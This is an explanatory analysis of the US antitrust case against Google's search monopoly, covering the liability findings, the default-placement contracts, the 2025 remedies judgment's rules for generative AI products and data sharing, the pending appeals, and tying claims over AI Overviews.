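The first market is general search services. Courts define a market by asking which products customers treat as reasonable substitutes. Google argued that it also competes with specialised sites such as Amazon for shopping and Expedia for travel. Mehta left these sites out of the market because only a general search engine tries to answer every query and direct people to the rest of the web, and he saw the specialised sites as complements to Google.

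The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out Mehta's findings on market share. Google handled 80% of US queries in 2009. By 2020 it handled nearly 90% overall and nearly 95% on mobile devices, while Bing, the second-largest search engine, had 6% overall and 1.3% on mobile. A large share doesn't prove monopoly power if new companies can easily enter the market. Mehta found that they couldn't, because a search engine costs an enormous amount to build and Google had both the dominant brand and control of the main ways to reach users.

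The second market is general search text advertising, the adverts that look like ordinary links on a results page. Advertisers bid for them to appear when a query contains certain words. Google also sells product adverts, but only for physical goods, so a plumber or an insurer can't use them instead. Google had 88% of this market. Mehta also had direct evidence of monopoly power, since Google had raised prices, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without considering what its competitors charged.

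### The agreements

Google's largest contract was with Apple. In 2002 Apple licensed Google Search for its Safari browser without exclusivity or payment. In 2005 Google, worried that Yahoo might replace it, began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the exclusive default. In 2009 and 2012 Apple asked to be free to choose other defaults and still receive a share, but Google refused. The companies last renewed the contract in 2021, through 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022. It also paid Mozilla to be the default in the Firefox browser.

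Google used two kinds of contract for Android phones. In the first, it gave manufacturers a free licence to its apps, including the Play Store, which is nearly essential on an Android phone. In return, manufacturers had to put Google's search box on the home screen and install the Chrome browser, where Google is the default. In the second, Google shared advertising revenue with Samsung, Motorola and the carriers AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, which agreed to make Google the default in certain places and not to install or promote similar search services.

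Google's payments to all its distributors came to $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times as much as all its other search costs combined.

The browser contracts did not expressly require exclusivity. Apple could sell bookmarks in Safari to Bing and Yahoo, and users could change the default. Mehta nevertheless held that the contracts were exclusive because they reserved the default position for Google, and that position was by far the most efficient way to reach users. Many people don't know that their browser has a default search engine, and few ever change it.

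Mehta reasoned similarly about Android. The app licence allowed manufacturers to install a second browser or search box, but only Samsung did, because the others thought duplicate apps made a phone worse. Manufacturers and carriers could also refuse the revenue-sharing contracts, but none did, and he found that they would have had to give up too much money.

### How defaults protect the monopoly

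Mehta found that the contracts set up a feedback loop that begins with queries. About 50% of US queries went through search boxes and browsers where a contract made Google the default. Another 20% came through Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices.

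For each query, a search engine records which result the user clicks, how long they stay on the results page, and whether they come back to it after following a link. Google trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of this data, and Microsoft would need more than 17 years to collect the same amount. That ratio of about 16 to 1 is close to the 15 to 1 ratio between the two companies' shares of queries, so the gap in data comes almost entirely from the gap in queries.

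The data then improves the results. It helps an engine decide which pages to add to its index, interpret misspelled queries, rank pages and answer rare questions. Engineers also use it to test new features. A small engine gains more from each additional query than a large one does, so a query that goes to Google instead of Bing hurts Bing more than it helps Google.

Better results attract more users, who bring in more advertising revenue. According to Google, only about 20% of its queries have a commercial purpose, but these earned it $146 billion worldwide in 2021. Advertisers divide their budgets among search engines roughly by market share. Data on which adverts people click also helps Google choose adverts that earn more.

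Finally, Google uses the revenue to pay for the next default contract. Suppose Google earns $100 from the searches in a browser and pays the developer $35. If a rival became the default, it would earn half as much per search, and a third of the searches would go back to Google because users dislike the change. The rival would earn about $33, so it could give the developer all of it and still offer less than Google. Microsoft did offer Apple 100% of Bing's advertising revenue, but Mehta found that no price Microsoft could offer would have made switching to Bing more profitable for Apple.

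The contracts therefore closed off, or "foreclosed", about 50% of the market for general search and 45% of the market for text adverts. These figures are the share of each market that the contracts covered. Rivals would not have won all of that share without the contracts, because many people would have chosen Google anyway.

Mehta also found that the contracts discouraged investment. Google's payments gave Apple a reason not to launch its own search engine, and investors avoided the field because even a good new engine couldn't reach enough users. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and an AI-based ranking model that could answer 60% of queries without outside help. It closed within four years, partly because it had no efficient way to reach users.

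### Did Google win on quality?

Google's main defence was that it had the best search engine and that Apple and Mozilla had chosen it for that reason. Mehta agreed with much of this. He found that Google had long been the best search engine, particularly on mobile devices, and that it had hired skilled engineers and innovated consistently. In a 2021 study, Apple found Google better than Bing wherever people searched on Apple devices.

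The best evidence in Google's favour comes from Firefox. Mozilla made Yahoo the default in 2014, and searches fell as users moved away from Yahoo. Mozilla later went back to Google. This shows that users care about quality and that some will change a default they dislike. But Yahoo had also added more adverts to its results, and by 2014 Google had already benefited from years of default contracts.

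Evidence from Windows computers supports both sides. They come with Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing by default. Google still has 80% of searches on Windows, largely because people download Chrome. But Mehta found that Bing had about 80% of searches among people who stayed with Edge. Some of them may prefer Bing, but its share is so much higher among them than elsewhere that the default must explain part of it.

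Mehta answered that a company with the best product can still break the law if it protects its position with exclusive contracts. He also rejected Google's claim that its rivals had a fair chance to compete for the contracts, because distributors renewed them without seriously considering an alternative. In his view, Google's higher quality came partly from the loop, so that quality couldn't fully justify the contracts that kept the loop going.

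Google also argued that the contracts had benefits, including better browsers, more searching and safer phones. Mehta found that Google hadn't shown why any of these required exclusivity. For example, a browser needs a search engine that works when someone first opens it, but that doesn't require Google to be the exclusive default.

### The claims that failed

Google won on several other claims. In August 2023, before the trial, Mehta dismissed the Colorado group's claim that Google had harmed specialised search services, such as travel sites, by limiting how they appeared on its results page. The states hadn't shown that this harmed competition in the markets they had defined. He also dismissed claims about Google's agreements for its voice assistant and internet-connected devices. The 2024 ruling therefore covers how Google reached its users and doesn't decide whether Google may favour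 its own material on the results page.

Another claim concerned SA360, a Google tool for buying adverts on several search engines. The states said Google had been slow to add features for adverts on Bing. The claim failed because Google had no legal duty to deal with Microsoft and the states hadn't proved any harm to competition, as the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett (2024) explains. Mehta also found that Google had no monopoly over search advertising as a whole, which includes adverts on sites such as Amazon.

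The judge criticised Google for failing to preserve employees' chat messages but didn't penalise it. The Justice Department still raises the issue, and says Google systematically destroyed such messages for years after it had a duty to keep them.

### The appeal

On 22 May 2026, Google filed its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* with the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, asking it to reverse the whole ruling. Appeals courts decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge, but they overturn the judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. PPC Land notes that Google therefore accepts most of Mehta's account of the facts and argues that he applied the wrong law to them.

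Google's central argument concerns Mehta's test for illegal conduct, which was whether the contracts reasonably appeared capable of helping Google keep its monopoly. Google says that this test only shows whether conduct had an effect, and that a court must first establish that the conduct was exclusionary. Otherwise, a monopolist could break the law simply by offering the best product at the best price, since that also helps it keep its monopoly. Google wrote in a later filing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October.

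The U.S. Department of Justice replies that Mehta already made this distinction. The definition he used covers only conduct "other than competition on the merits", and he found the contracts exclusive before considering their effects. Google will therefore struggle to win this argument unless it can also show that the contracts weren't exclusive.

Google argues that a contract can't be exclusive if it lets the other party deal with rivals. The government relies on *United States v. Microsoft*, a 2001 decision in which the D.C. Circuit treated contracts as exclusive when they tied up the most efficient ways to distribute a browser. The full court decided that case, so a three-judge panel can't overrule it, and Google has to show that its contracts were different. Google points out that Apple wanted Safari to have a single default. But Apple also asked twice for more freedom to choose that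 default, which suggests that the exclusive terms weren't simply Apple's preference.

Google also attributes 28% of US queries to the Safari and Firefox contracts and 19% to the Android contracts, which together make up the roughly 50% in Mehta's ruling. If the browser contracts were lawful, only the 19% would be left. In *Microsoft*, the court wrote that exclusive contracts usually have to cover about 40% to 50% of a market to be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, but that a monopolist might break Section 2 with less. Losing the browser contracts would therefore badly weaken the government's case but might not end it. The government argues that the ruling should stand even then.

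Lastly, Google challenges the liability finding by arguing that the market should include specialised sites, since people can shop for a blender on Amazon or Google. Google's own figures weaken this argument, because about 80% of its queries aren't commercial. People can't use a shopping site to find out how to perform CPR, which is one of Google's examples. Google's best reply is that it earns money only from the other 20%, where it does compete with these sites.

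The two sides also disagree about what the government has to prove. In a brief supporting the government, *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy*, the American Antitrust Institute says that Google wants plaintiffs to show that a rival would have won the default without the payments, and that no precedent requires this. Such proof would be very hard to find because Google has paid Apple for exclusivity since 2005, so nobody knows how good a rival might have become with the queries that come through the default.

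The government has also appealed, but only because Mehta refused to ban payments for defaults. Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026, and the D.C. Circuit takes about a year from that point to decide a case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). This one will probably take longer. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked the court to give the case priority so that it could hear oral argument as early as 9 December. But the government's final brief, filed on 21 October, was still marked "oral argument not yet scheduled", and the court doesn't appear to have announced a date since. If Google wins on liability, Mehta's remedies will be overturned too.

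## What does the US judgment require of Google's AI products?

The 2025 judgment limits how Google can get its AI products onto other companies' phones and browsers. It also requires Google to share search data and results with rivals, including chatbot companies. It doesn't stop Google from putting AI answers on its own results page, and it doesn't cover their accuracy. Google and the government have both appealed, so the terms may still change.

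### How generative AI entered the case

The government sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Chatbots barely featured in the 2023 trial but had become central by the 2025 hearing on remedies. The US District Court for the District of Columbia noted in its September 2025 opinion that the first witness there presented generative AI as an emerging competitor to search engines.

Eddy Cue, an Apple executive and a witness for Google, gave some of the strongest testimony. He said that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. When a lawyer asked who could challenge Google for the default position in Safari, Cue said he didn't think the existing search engines could, but that Perplexity and OpenAI had a chance.

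Judge Amit Mehta concluded from evidence of this kind that chatbots threaten Google's search monopoly and that helping their makers could bring competition back to search, so he gave AI companies access to Google's data. He also concluded that Google could repeat its old conduct by using contracts to give Gemini the position that Search already had, so he restricted contracts over Gemini.

Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025 and told the two sides to draft a judgment together. They disagreed on so much that they submitted competing drafts. On 5 December he issued the *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) and a second opinion explaining its wording.

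### Which products count as AI products

The judgment applies to any "GenAI Product", meaning an application, service or feature that uses generative AI and whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information.

The government wanted the judgment to cover anything that used generative AI. In the December opinion, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that definition because it would have included AI features in Google Photos, Gmail and Drive, which have nothing to do with the search monopoly. Google proposed narrower terms, tied largely to mobile apps, but Mehta thought these might cover only two of its AI products, Gemini and the older voice assistant, Google Assistant. His definition combines the government's broad list of product types with Google's test of what the product is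 for.

The judgment names the Gemini app as an example. AI Overviews and AI Mode also seem to fit the definition, which covers features as well as apps, because both are designed to answer questions. This makes little difference to the results page, because the contract clauses govern Google's dealings with other companies, not the design of its own website.

Mehta defined "Google" to include other Alphabet companies, such as the AI laboratory DeepMind, that control or oversee the products concerned, so Google can't escape the judgment by moving Gemini to a sister company. But he excluded devices that run ChromeOS, the operating system on Chromebooks, because the Chrome browser is the main interface on those computers and Google hasn't been able to separate the browser from the operating system.

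### The contract bans

The first part of the judgment sets rules for Google's contracts with phone makers, mobile carriers, browser developers and Apple. Most of these rules bar Google from making one deal depend on another.

| Clause | What Google may not do in the United States |
|---|---|
| III.A–D | License the Play Store or any other Google app on condition that the device also carries Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or an AI product such as Gemini |
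| III.E–G | Pay a phone maker or carrier, or license apps to it, on condition that it keeps out rival search engines, browsers or AI products |
| III.H–J | Make payment for placing one of these products depend on placing another, or on placing the same one elsewhere |
| III.K | Require or pay for placement under a contract that lasts more than a year |
| III.L–M | Make payment for one default in a browser or Apple feature depend on also getting another |

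Google accepted rules of this kind but wanted looser ones for Gemini. Its draft would have barred it from using the Play Store, Search or Chrome to force phone makers to install Gemini, but would have let it use Google Maps or YouTube that way. Google could then have required a phone maker to take Gemini in order to get Maps. Google's lawyers argued that Gemini had no market power and that the trial had not been about AI.

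Mehta called this proposal "self-defeating". He reasoned that a court can forbid conduct of the same type as the illegal conduct, even when it involves a new product. Google also claimed that Microsoft attached similar conditions to its Copilot chatbot. Mehta found no evidence of this beyond what Google's lawyer said, and added that the remedy was meant to let others compete, not to keep Google level with them.

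The rules also cover conditions that never appear in a contract. Google's draft barred it from entering agreements that contained certain terms. The government objected that Google could still refuse to license the Play Store to a company that wouldn't install Search, because a refusal is not an agreement. Mehta therefore adopted the simpler wording "Google shall not condition".

Google proposed contracts lasting several years that a partner could leave each year without a fee. Mehta preferred contracts that end after one year. With a fixed end date, partners have to reconsider Google each year, and rivals know when to prepare a bid. The court also avoids arguments over whether a contract that looks easy to leave contains some incentive to stay.

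The judgment separates payments to browser makers and Apple more finely than the government first asked. Google may pay Apple to make a Google product the default in Safari, in the Siri assistant or in Spotlight, Apple's built-in device search. But Google may not make any of those payments depend on another, and the contract must allow Apple to promote rival search engines and AI products. The separation also applies to individual devices, even two iPhones of the same model. Mehta conceded that a company like Mozilla, which makes only a browser, may not be able to set defaults phone by phone.

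These clauses concern what Google gives Apple in return for a default. A deal in which Apple pays Google for a Gemini model and runs it inside Siri would be harder to classify. The judgment defines a Google AI product as one "offered by Google", and Apple could say that it offers Siri itself. But the definition of payment includes anything of value, such as technical support or preferential licence terms, so a cheap licence for the model could count as payment if Apple had to make a Google product the default to get it.

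### What a phone maker can do

Suppose a manufacturer is planning a phone for the US market. It wants the Play Store, Maps and YouTube, with Google as the search engine, but would like a rival chatbot to open when someone holds down the side button. Google offers to pay $6 a phone for the search box and $2 to have the button open its own chatbot instead.

If Google could refuse to pay for the search box unless it also got the button, a manufacturer that gave the button to a rival would lose $8 a phone. The rival would have to make up that loss, less whatever the manufacturer could earn by selling the search box to another search engine. Under the judgment, the manufacturer keeps the $6 for the search box, and the rival only has to beat the $2 for the button. Google can't withhold the Play Store or Maps in response, and the manufacturer can reconsider a year later.

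Google can still raise its own offer for the button to $5 and fund it from its search profits, because the judgment regulates the conditions Google attaches to its payments but does not limit their size.

Clause III.N lets Google deliver its Search app, Google Assistant and its AI products in a single software package, provided that the manufacturer can turn off users' access to any product it has declined to license. This spares Google from building a separate package for each combination of licensed products. A phone with a rival's chatbot could therefore also contain a disabled copy of Gemini, which the owner couldn't open but which might take up storage.

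The judgment gives the right to disable to the manufacturer. A person who buys a phone with Gemini on it gains no right to remove it or to receive Google Search without AI answers. A manufacturer might argue that Google can't license the Search app on condition that it includes AI Mode, since clause III.D covers any Google app and any Google AI product. That reading would stretch a clause Mehta wrote about distributing products and conflict with his refusal to regulate how Google combines its own products.

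### Which rivals get help, and what they get

The second part of the judgment is for Qualified Competitors. To become one, a company must meet data security standards, agree to regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for general search or search adverts. Mehta added the words "or with" so that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify even if their chatbots aren't strictly search engines. Companies must reapply for certification every year. The government called this red tape, but Mehta worried that a company might drop its plans to compete after receiving sensitive data.

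A Qualified Competitor is entitled to two sets of data and pays only the small extra cost to Google of providing each one. The first covers Google's index. For each page, Google must supply an identifying number, the web address, any duplicates, the times when its crawler first found the page and last visited it, a spam score, and a marker for the type of device. The U.S. Department of Justice describes this as a one-time snapshot. The data doesn't include the text of the pages, so a rival must still fetch the pages and rank them itself.

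The second set records how people in the United States use Google's results. Google must hand over the user data behind two of its systems, a statistical model called GLUE and the RankEmbed models, whose signals also help Google find pages for Gemini. It must do so at least twice. Google does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or trained language models. Rivals also get no data on adverts, because the government had not shown how sharing it would increase competition.

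Companies can't sell or pass on the data without permission, since even records stripped of names may contain sensitive information about individuals. The companies may use the data to improve a search engine or chatbot and to answer particular queries. Google had wanted to limit this use to products for people in the United States. Mehta dropped the restriction because a company that runs one system worldwide would have had to build a second one.

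Building an index takes time, so Google must also supply its search results to Qualified Competitors, which is called syndication. When a rival sends a query, Google returns its ranked web results, along with spelling corrections and similar help with the query. It also returns maps, images and other content of the kinds it already provides to syndication customers. Google doesn't have to supply AI Overviews, so a chatbot company gets material for an answer but has to write the answer itself.

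Each syndication licence lasts five years, even if the company signs it near the end of the judgment's six-year term. Google must offer a price no worse than the one it offers other customers. Google had wanted "ordinary commercial terms" to apply throughout the licences, but DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes itself on privacy, warned that Google could then reject privacy protections as not ordinary. Mehta mostly sided with DuckDuckGo.

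Mehta also refused to let Google dictate how rivals display the results. Google's usual contracts may require a "Powered by Google" label or forbid the customer to change the order of the links. OpenAI had testified that it wasn't trying to recreate a page of ten blue links, and a rule preserving that page would have made the results far less useful to a chatbot. But Qualified Competitors can't train their models on the syndicated results or resell them. Mehta intended syndication as a temporary way for a company to serve users while it builds its own search technology with help from the shared data.

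### What happens when a chatbot writes its own searches?

In the first year, a Qualified Competitor may use Google's results for no more than 40% of its annual US queries. The share must then fall over the five years, at a rate the court will set. The judgment also limits syndication to queries that come "from human end users" in the United States and excludes "synthetic queries" without defining them.

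That gap matters because many chatbots don't search for the user's exact words. If someone asks a chatbot about the safe dose of a painkiller and then types "and for a child?", no search engine could answer the second question without the first. The chatbot has to write a new query that combines the two, and it may send several to cover age, weight and warnings.

On a strict reading, a query written by a language model is synthetic and Google can refuse it. A chatbot could then send Google only what the user typed, which would make syndication nearly useless in a long conversation. On a looser reading, the query still comes from a human because a person asked the question, and the exclusion covers queries that a company generates in bulk with no user waiting for a reply.

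The looser reading fits the rest of the judgment better. The judgment requires Google to respond to queries "issued or submitted by" a rival and to provide help that includes modifying and expanding queries, so a changed query can evidently still count as a human's. Mehta also expected OpenAI to be able to repackage the results for a chatbot. He separately described syndication as a way to serve users, not as a tool for developing a search engine. A company that sent Google millions of invented queries to study its rankings would be using syndication to develop a search engine. The exclusion can sensibly serve to block that use without covering the follow-up about the child.

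Some cases would remain doubtful even then. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to look for cheap flights every morning for a month. A person would have made the request, but software would choose the wording and timing of the 30 searches.

The 40% cap raises a related problem, because one prompt can lead to several searches. A chatbot might receive 100 million US prompts a year and run three searches for each. If every search counts as a query, the company has 300 million queries and can send 120 million of them to Google, enough to cover 40 million prompts in full. If the cap is 40% of prompts but each search counts against it, the company can send only 40 million searches, enough to cover about 13 million prompts, or 13% of the total. The judgment leaves how to count queries to the court, which will consult the government and a committee of experts.

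Google faces no such limits when Gemini uses Google's own search systems. A narrow definition of a human query would therefore put rivals at a disadvantage in the product that Mehta brought into the case to encourage competition.

### Who carries it out, and when

The committee of experts, called the Technical Committee, has five members. The federal government, the Colorado group of states and Google each choose one, and a majority of those three selects the other two. The members can interview Google's staff and inspect its source code, and Google pays their costs. They help the government to set security standards, assess applicants and investigate complaints. They deal only with compliance with the judgment, so they would not handle a complaint that an AI Overview gave the wrong dose of a medicine.

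Mehta set a series of deadlines:

| Step | Latest date under the judgment |
|---|---|
| Court appoints the Technical Committee | 3 February 2026 |
| Most other clauses take effect | 3 February 2026 |
| Government and committee submit template licences for syndication | 4 April 2026 |
| Government files its first status report | 4 May 2026 |
| Government and committee submit a template licence for shared data | 3 August 2026 |
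| Judgment expires, unless the court extends it | 3 February 2032 |

Google must provide the index data within 30 days after the government, advised by the committee, certifies a competitor, unless the court grants more time. The user data takes longer because the government must first decide which privacy safeguards to apply, and Google then has up to six months to build them. In October 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice still described data sharing and syndication as measures that "will help thaw" the market.

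An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an order like this one, so Google has to comply unless a court grants a stay. Outsiders may find it hard to judge how well it is complying, because members of the Technical Committee can't speak publicly about their work and their reports are confidential. The government does have to update the court.

Google changed some of its contracts before the judgment. By the time of the remedies hearing, it had rewritten its revenue-sharing deals so that partners could choose search products for each device and each place on it. Weeks before the hearing, it sent letters to three Android partners giving up terms that had limited their freedom to install and promote rival AI assistants. Mehta took these changes as a sign that the case was already affecting Google's behaviour. Comparing the phone market just before and just after the judgment might therefore underestimate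 the lawsuit's effect.

### What the judgment leaves alone

Google may still place AI Overviews above the links, promote AI Mode on its results page and build Gemini into Chrome. The government had asked for a ban on self-preferencing that would have restricted some of this integration, but Mehta refused.

His first reason, a legal one, was that he had never found that Google broke the law by favouring its own products. Google Search is openly the default in Chrome, yet the government had never alleged that this was illegal. The one claim of self-preferencing he had considered, about Google's SA360 advertising tool, had failed. A court can forbid conduct of the same type as a proven violation, but not every future breach of antitrust law.

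He also thought the ban would handicap Google in AI. Meta offers its AI through Instagram and WhatsApp, xAI offers Grok through the social network X, Microsoft has built Copilot into Bing and its Edge browser, and Perplexity has launched a browser with its answer engine built in. The ban would have stopped Google from promoting Gemini in Chrome, while these competitors could keep promoting their AI through their own products.

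This is in tension with Mehta's answer three months later, when Google asked for the freedom Microsoft supposedly had to attach conditions to its AI. He replied that parity with competitors wasn't the point. His first reason can reconcile the two positions, because conditions imposed on phone makers resemble the contracts he had found illegal, while building Gemini into Chrome doesn't. But then his reasoning rests mainly on the legal argument, and the comparison with Meta and Microsoft adds less than it seems to.

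Finally, Mehta found the evidence thin. The government feared that AICore, a part of Android that runs Google's AI on the phone itself, would stop rival models from using the specialised chips they need, but the evidence showed that they could still use them. The government also complained about Circle to Search, which lets people search for something by drawing a circle round it on the screen, but phone makers can connect that feature to a search engine other than Google.

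The government's main examples concerned Android, Chrome and Google's visual search tool, not AI Overviews. Even if Mehta had granted the ban, it might not have changed the top of the results page. The government would also have had to argue that an AI answer there harms rival search engines or chatbots.

Mehta also rejected several other proposals, the best known of which would have forced Google to sell Chrome. He held that breaking up a company requires clearer proof that illegal conduct created its power, and that Google's success owed much to a good product. More than 80% of Chrome's monthly users live outside the United States, although the case concerned only the US market. Chrome also relies on Google's systems for security, accounts and updates. The government's own economist estimated that a sale would move only about 7% of the market to rivals.

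Google doesn't have to show choice screens, which let users pick a search engine from a list. Mehta said courts should avoid dictating product design, and that nobody had shown the screens increase competition among search engines. He also rejected a proposal to make Google sell Android if certain conditions were met, a public education campaign, and a rule giving publishers more say over how Google uses their content. He refused a general ban on getting around the judgment because its wording was too vague for Google to know what it prohibited.

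### Can a remedy cover a technology that wasn't on trial?

Google's appeal challenges the decision to include AI companies among the Qualified Competitors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google argues that generative AI was not part of the markets defined at trial or the findings against the company. Many outsiders have filed briefs in the case, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Apple, Samsung and the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group.

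The dispute centres on the government's earlier case against Microsoft. Courts found that Microsoft had protected its Windows monopoly by suppressing middleware, software such as the Netscape browser that could run programs on different operating systems. In 2002 the judge who set the remedy also ordered Microsoft to share technical information with makers of server software, although this was not among the middleware Microsoft had been found to suppress. She asked whether server software could work like middleware and had a reasonable chance of weakening Microsoft's hold on the market. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2004, and the same court will decide Google's appeal.

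Google accepts that a remedy can cover products outside the monopolised market if they help restore competition in that market. But it says chatbots don't help rival search engines, whereas middleware could have helped rival operating systems.

The Justice Department replies that chatbots can help a search engine by sending people to it, as Copilot does with Bing. It also argues that chatbots can take queries from Google directly. If a chatbot answers a question that someone would otherwise have typed into Google, Google loses a query even if Bing doesn't gain one. The second argument is more persuasive, and Cue's testimony about Safari supports it.

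Google's best counterargument comes from the same 2004 decision, in which the D.C. Circuit warned that judges have less freedom when they write rules for conduct that the trial didn't examine, because such rules might block new ways to serve consumers. Mehta acknowledged the warning. The warning seems to apply more strongly to a ban on AI features than to an order to share search data, because sharing data leaves Google free to develop its own products. Appeals courts also overturn remedies of this kind only for an abuse of discretion, which helps the government.

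Google's own proposals also weaken its position. It had offered to extend the contract bans to Gemini, so it now has to explain why AI belongs in one part of the remedy but not in the other. A narrow victory for Google might therefore leave the bans in place but cut chatbot companies off from data and syndicated results.

The judgment defines a general search engine as a service that responds to queries or prompts with links and other relevant information, and that tries to meet a broad range of needs. A chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources could arguably qualify under those words, which don't mention AI.

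Google also objects to sharing data with anyone. It says that Mehta should have worked out how much ground rivals would have gained without the illegal contracts, and then restored only that much. The government answers that nobody can reconstruct how the market would have developed over more than a decade without those contracts, and that the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar demand in *Microsoft*. In 2025 another federal appeals court upheld an order opening Google's Play Store to rivals without requiring such a calculation. If the D.C. Circuit agreed with Google, search engines and chatbot companies would probably both lose the data, since no one has produced the figure that Google wants.

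### The fight over payments

The government's appeal concerns Google's payments for the placement of its search and AI products. The government had asked Mehta to ban these payments, with some exceptions such as adverts in app stores. He refused because phone makers and browser developers would lose income, which might raise phone prices or leave less to spend on new features. He also cited a study which found that a ban would greatly reduce Google's market share but make consumers worse off, since most of them prefer Google.

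Mehta admitted that refusing to ban Google's payments to its partners could weaken his other remedies. Google earns more from each search, so it can pay more, and its partners have good reason to stay. He was more willing to allow the payments than he would have been in 2024 because AI companies had more money to bid with than rival search engines did. He also said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover.

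The U.S. Department of Justice argues that Mehta considered these matters in the wrong order. It relies on *United States v. du Pont*, a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court held that a remedy for an antitrust violation must first be effective. A judge can pick the remedy that does less harm to others only when he has more than one effective remedy. The government says that Mehta never decided whether his remedy would work without a payment ban, so he had no basis for weighing the harm to phone makers.

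It gives Apple as an example. Mehta had found that Google's payments discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine, apart from any effect on existing rivals. A one-year contract doesn't remove that incentive, because Apple would still give up billions of dollars by competing with Google. The government also points out that the study's estimate left out the long-term benefits of competition. People may prefer Google today partly because the contracts kept its rivals from improving.

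The argument about Apple is hard to answer, since nothing in the judgment addresses the problem directly. But the government is asking the D.C. Circuit only to send the case back to Mehta, not to impose the ban itself, so that he can apply what the government says is the correct test. He could then decide that data sharing and shorter contracts are enough, or consider a partial ban, for which he found too little evidence the first time.

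The government also says that delay could be harmful, because new AI products have created an opening in the search market that Google could close with payments before the courts order a stronger remedy. Gemini's growth gives this argument some support. According to Comscore, its share of US chatbot prompts rose by 13 percentage points between January and June 2026, while ChatGPT's fell by 20 points.

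Those figures don't show that payments caused the change. The five other assistants that Comscore tracked together gained about seven points, which suggests that Google hasn't already closed the market to competitors. People may have moved to Gemini because it improved or because Google promoted it in its own products, and a payment ban would affect neither. To separate these causes, the court would need to know how many people started using Gemini through a phone or browser placement that Google had paid for.

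## Is building AI answers into search a form of illegal tying?

Under US law, AI Overviews are probably not an illegal tie. Judge Mehta has twice rejected publishers' argument that they are, because he regards the summaries as part of the search engine. A contract that required phone makers to take Gemini in order to get the Play Store would be much easier to challenge. European law gives regulators other ways to act, but the European Commission has not yet decided how its rules on self-preferencing apply to AI answers.

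### The US test

Tying means supplying one product only on condition that the customer also takes a second, called the tied product. A plaintiff must show that the two are separate products, that the seller has market power in the first, that customers have no real choice about taking the tied product, and that the condition affects a substantial amount of trade in it.

In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court explained how to tell one product from two. A Louisiana hospital required surgical patients to use anaesthetists from a single firm. It argued that surgery and anaesthesia were one package, since nobody has major surgery without an anaesthetic. The Court held that products are separate if customers want them separately, even if they are used together. Patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist, so there were two services. The hospital still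 won, because 70% of patients in the area went to other hospitals and it had too little market power to force patients to use the firm.

The Court added that a tie harms competition only if the customer might otherwise have bought the tied product from another seller. If not, rival sellers lose no sales.

*United States v. Microsoft* adapted these rules to software. Microsoft had required computer makers to take its Internet Explorer browser with Windows, and the trial judge held this illegal without weighing its benefits. The D.C. Circuit overturned that ruling in 2001. It reasoned that when a company first combines two programs, customers have only used them separately, so judges using a test of separate demand could condemn a useful combination before anyone had tried it. Other companies also shipped browsers with their operating systems, which suggested that the combination had advantages.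 The court therefore called for the "rule of reason", under which judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The government then dropped the tying claim, so no court weighed them.

The D.C. Circuit did hold that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly by leaving Internet Explorer out of the Windows tool for removing programs and by mixing the browser's code with the operating system's. These choices discouraged computer makers from installing a rival browser, and Microsoft had not shown that they made Windows better. A company can therefore escape a tying claim over an integrated product and still violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act through that product's design.

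### AI Overviews on the results page

In March 2026 Mehta dismissed *Helena World Chronicle v. Google*, a case brought by two small newspaper publishers, as PPC Land reported. The publishers first claimed that Google forced them to supply news content in return for search traffic, then argued in a later brief that the tied product was AI Overviews. Mehta ruled that they could not change their claim in a brief, and he also rejected the new claim itself. The publishers had described AI Overviews as a search feature, and he found that demand for Google Search includes demand for everything on the results page. If AI Overviews were a separate product, he wrote, "then so is potentially every other type of search result Google delivers".

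Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, made the claim directly and also lost. Mehta dismissed its case and one from the education company Chegg on 30 September 2026 (PYMNTS, *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search*, 2026). According to Singh's *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (2026), Mehta again saw Search and its AI features as one integrated product.

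In Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim comments on Google AI antitrust litigation*, law professor Daryl Lim attributes the *Helena* dismissal to flaws in the complaint rather than to a rejection of the underlying theory. That is fair for most of the ruling, but even a better complaint might not show that the products are separate.

It could at least offer more evidence that people want AI answers and links separately. Millions of people ask ChatGPT or Perplexity for AI answers without wanting a page of links, and some schools want links without AI answers, an option Google's Web filter already provides. But Bing also puts AI summaries above its links, even though it has too few users to force the summaries on anyone. Under the reasoning in *Microsoft*, that suggests the combination has benefits. Mehta's view will probably hold for short summaries of web pages.

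The lack of an off switch resembles forcing but gives a tying claim only limited support. People who want no AI at all would not have gone to ChatGPT, so under *Jefferson Parish* their complaint shows no loss to rivals. The relevant users are those who would have asked a chatbot but stopped after reading the AI Overview. They can still open ChatGPT for free, unlike the surgical patients in *Jefferson Parish*, who had no use for a second anaesthetist. A court would also have to decide whether looking at a free summary counts as "buying" it.

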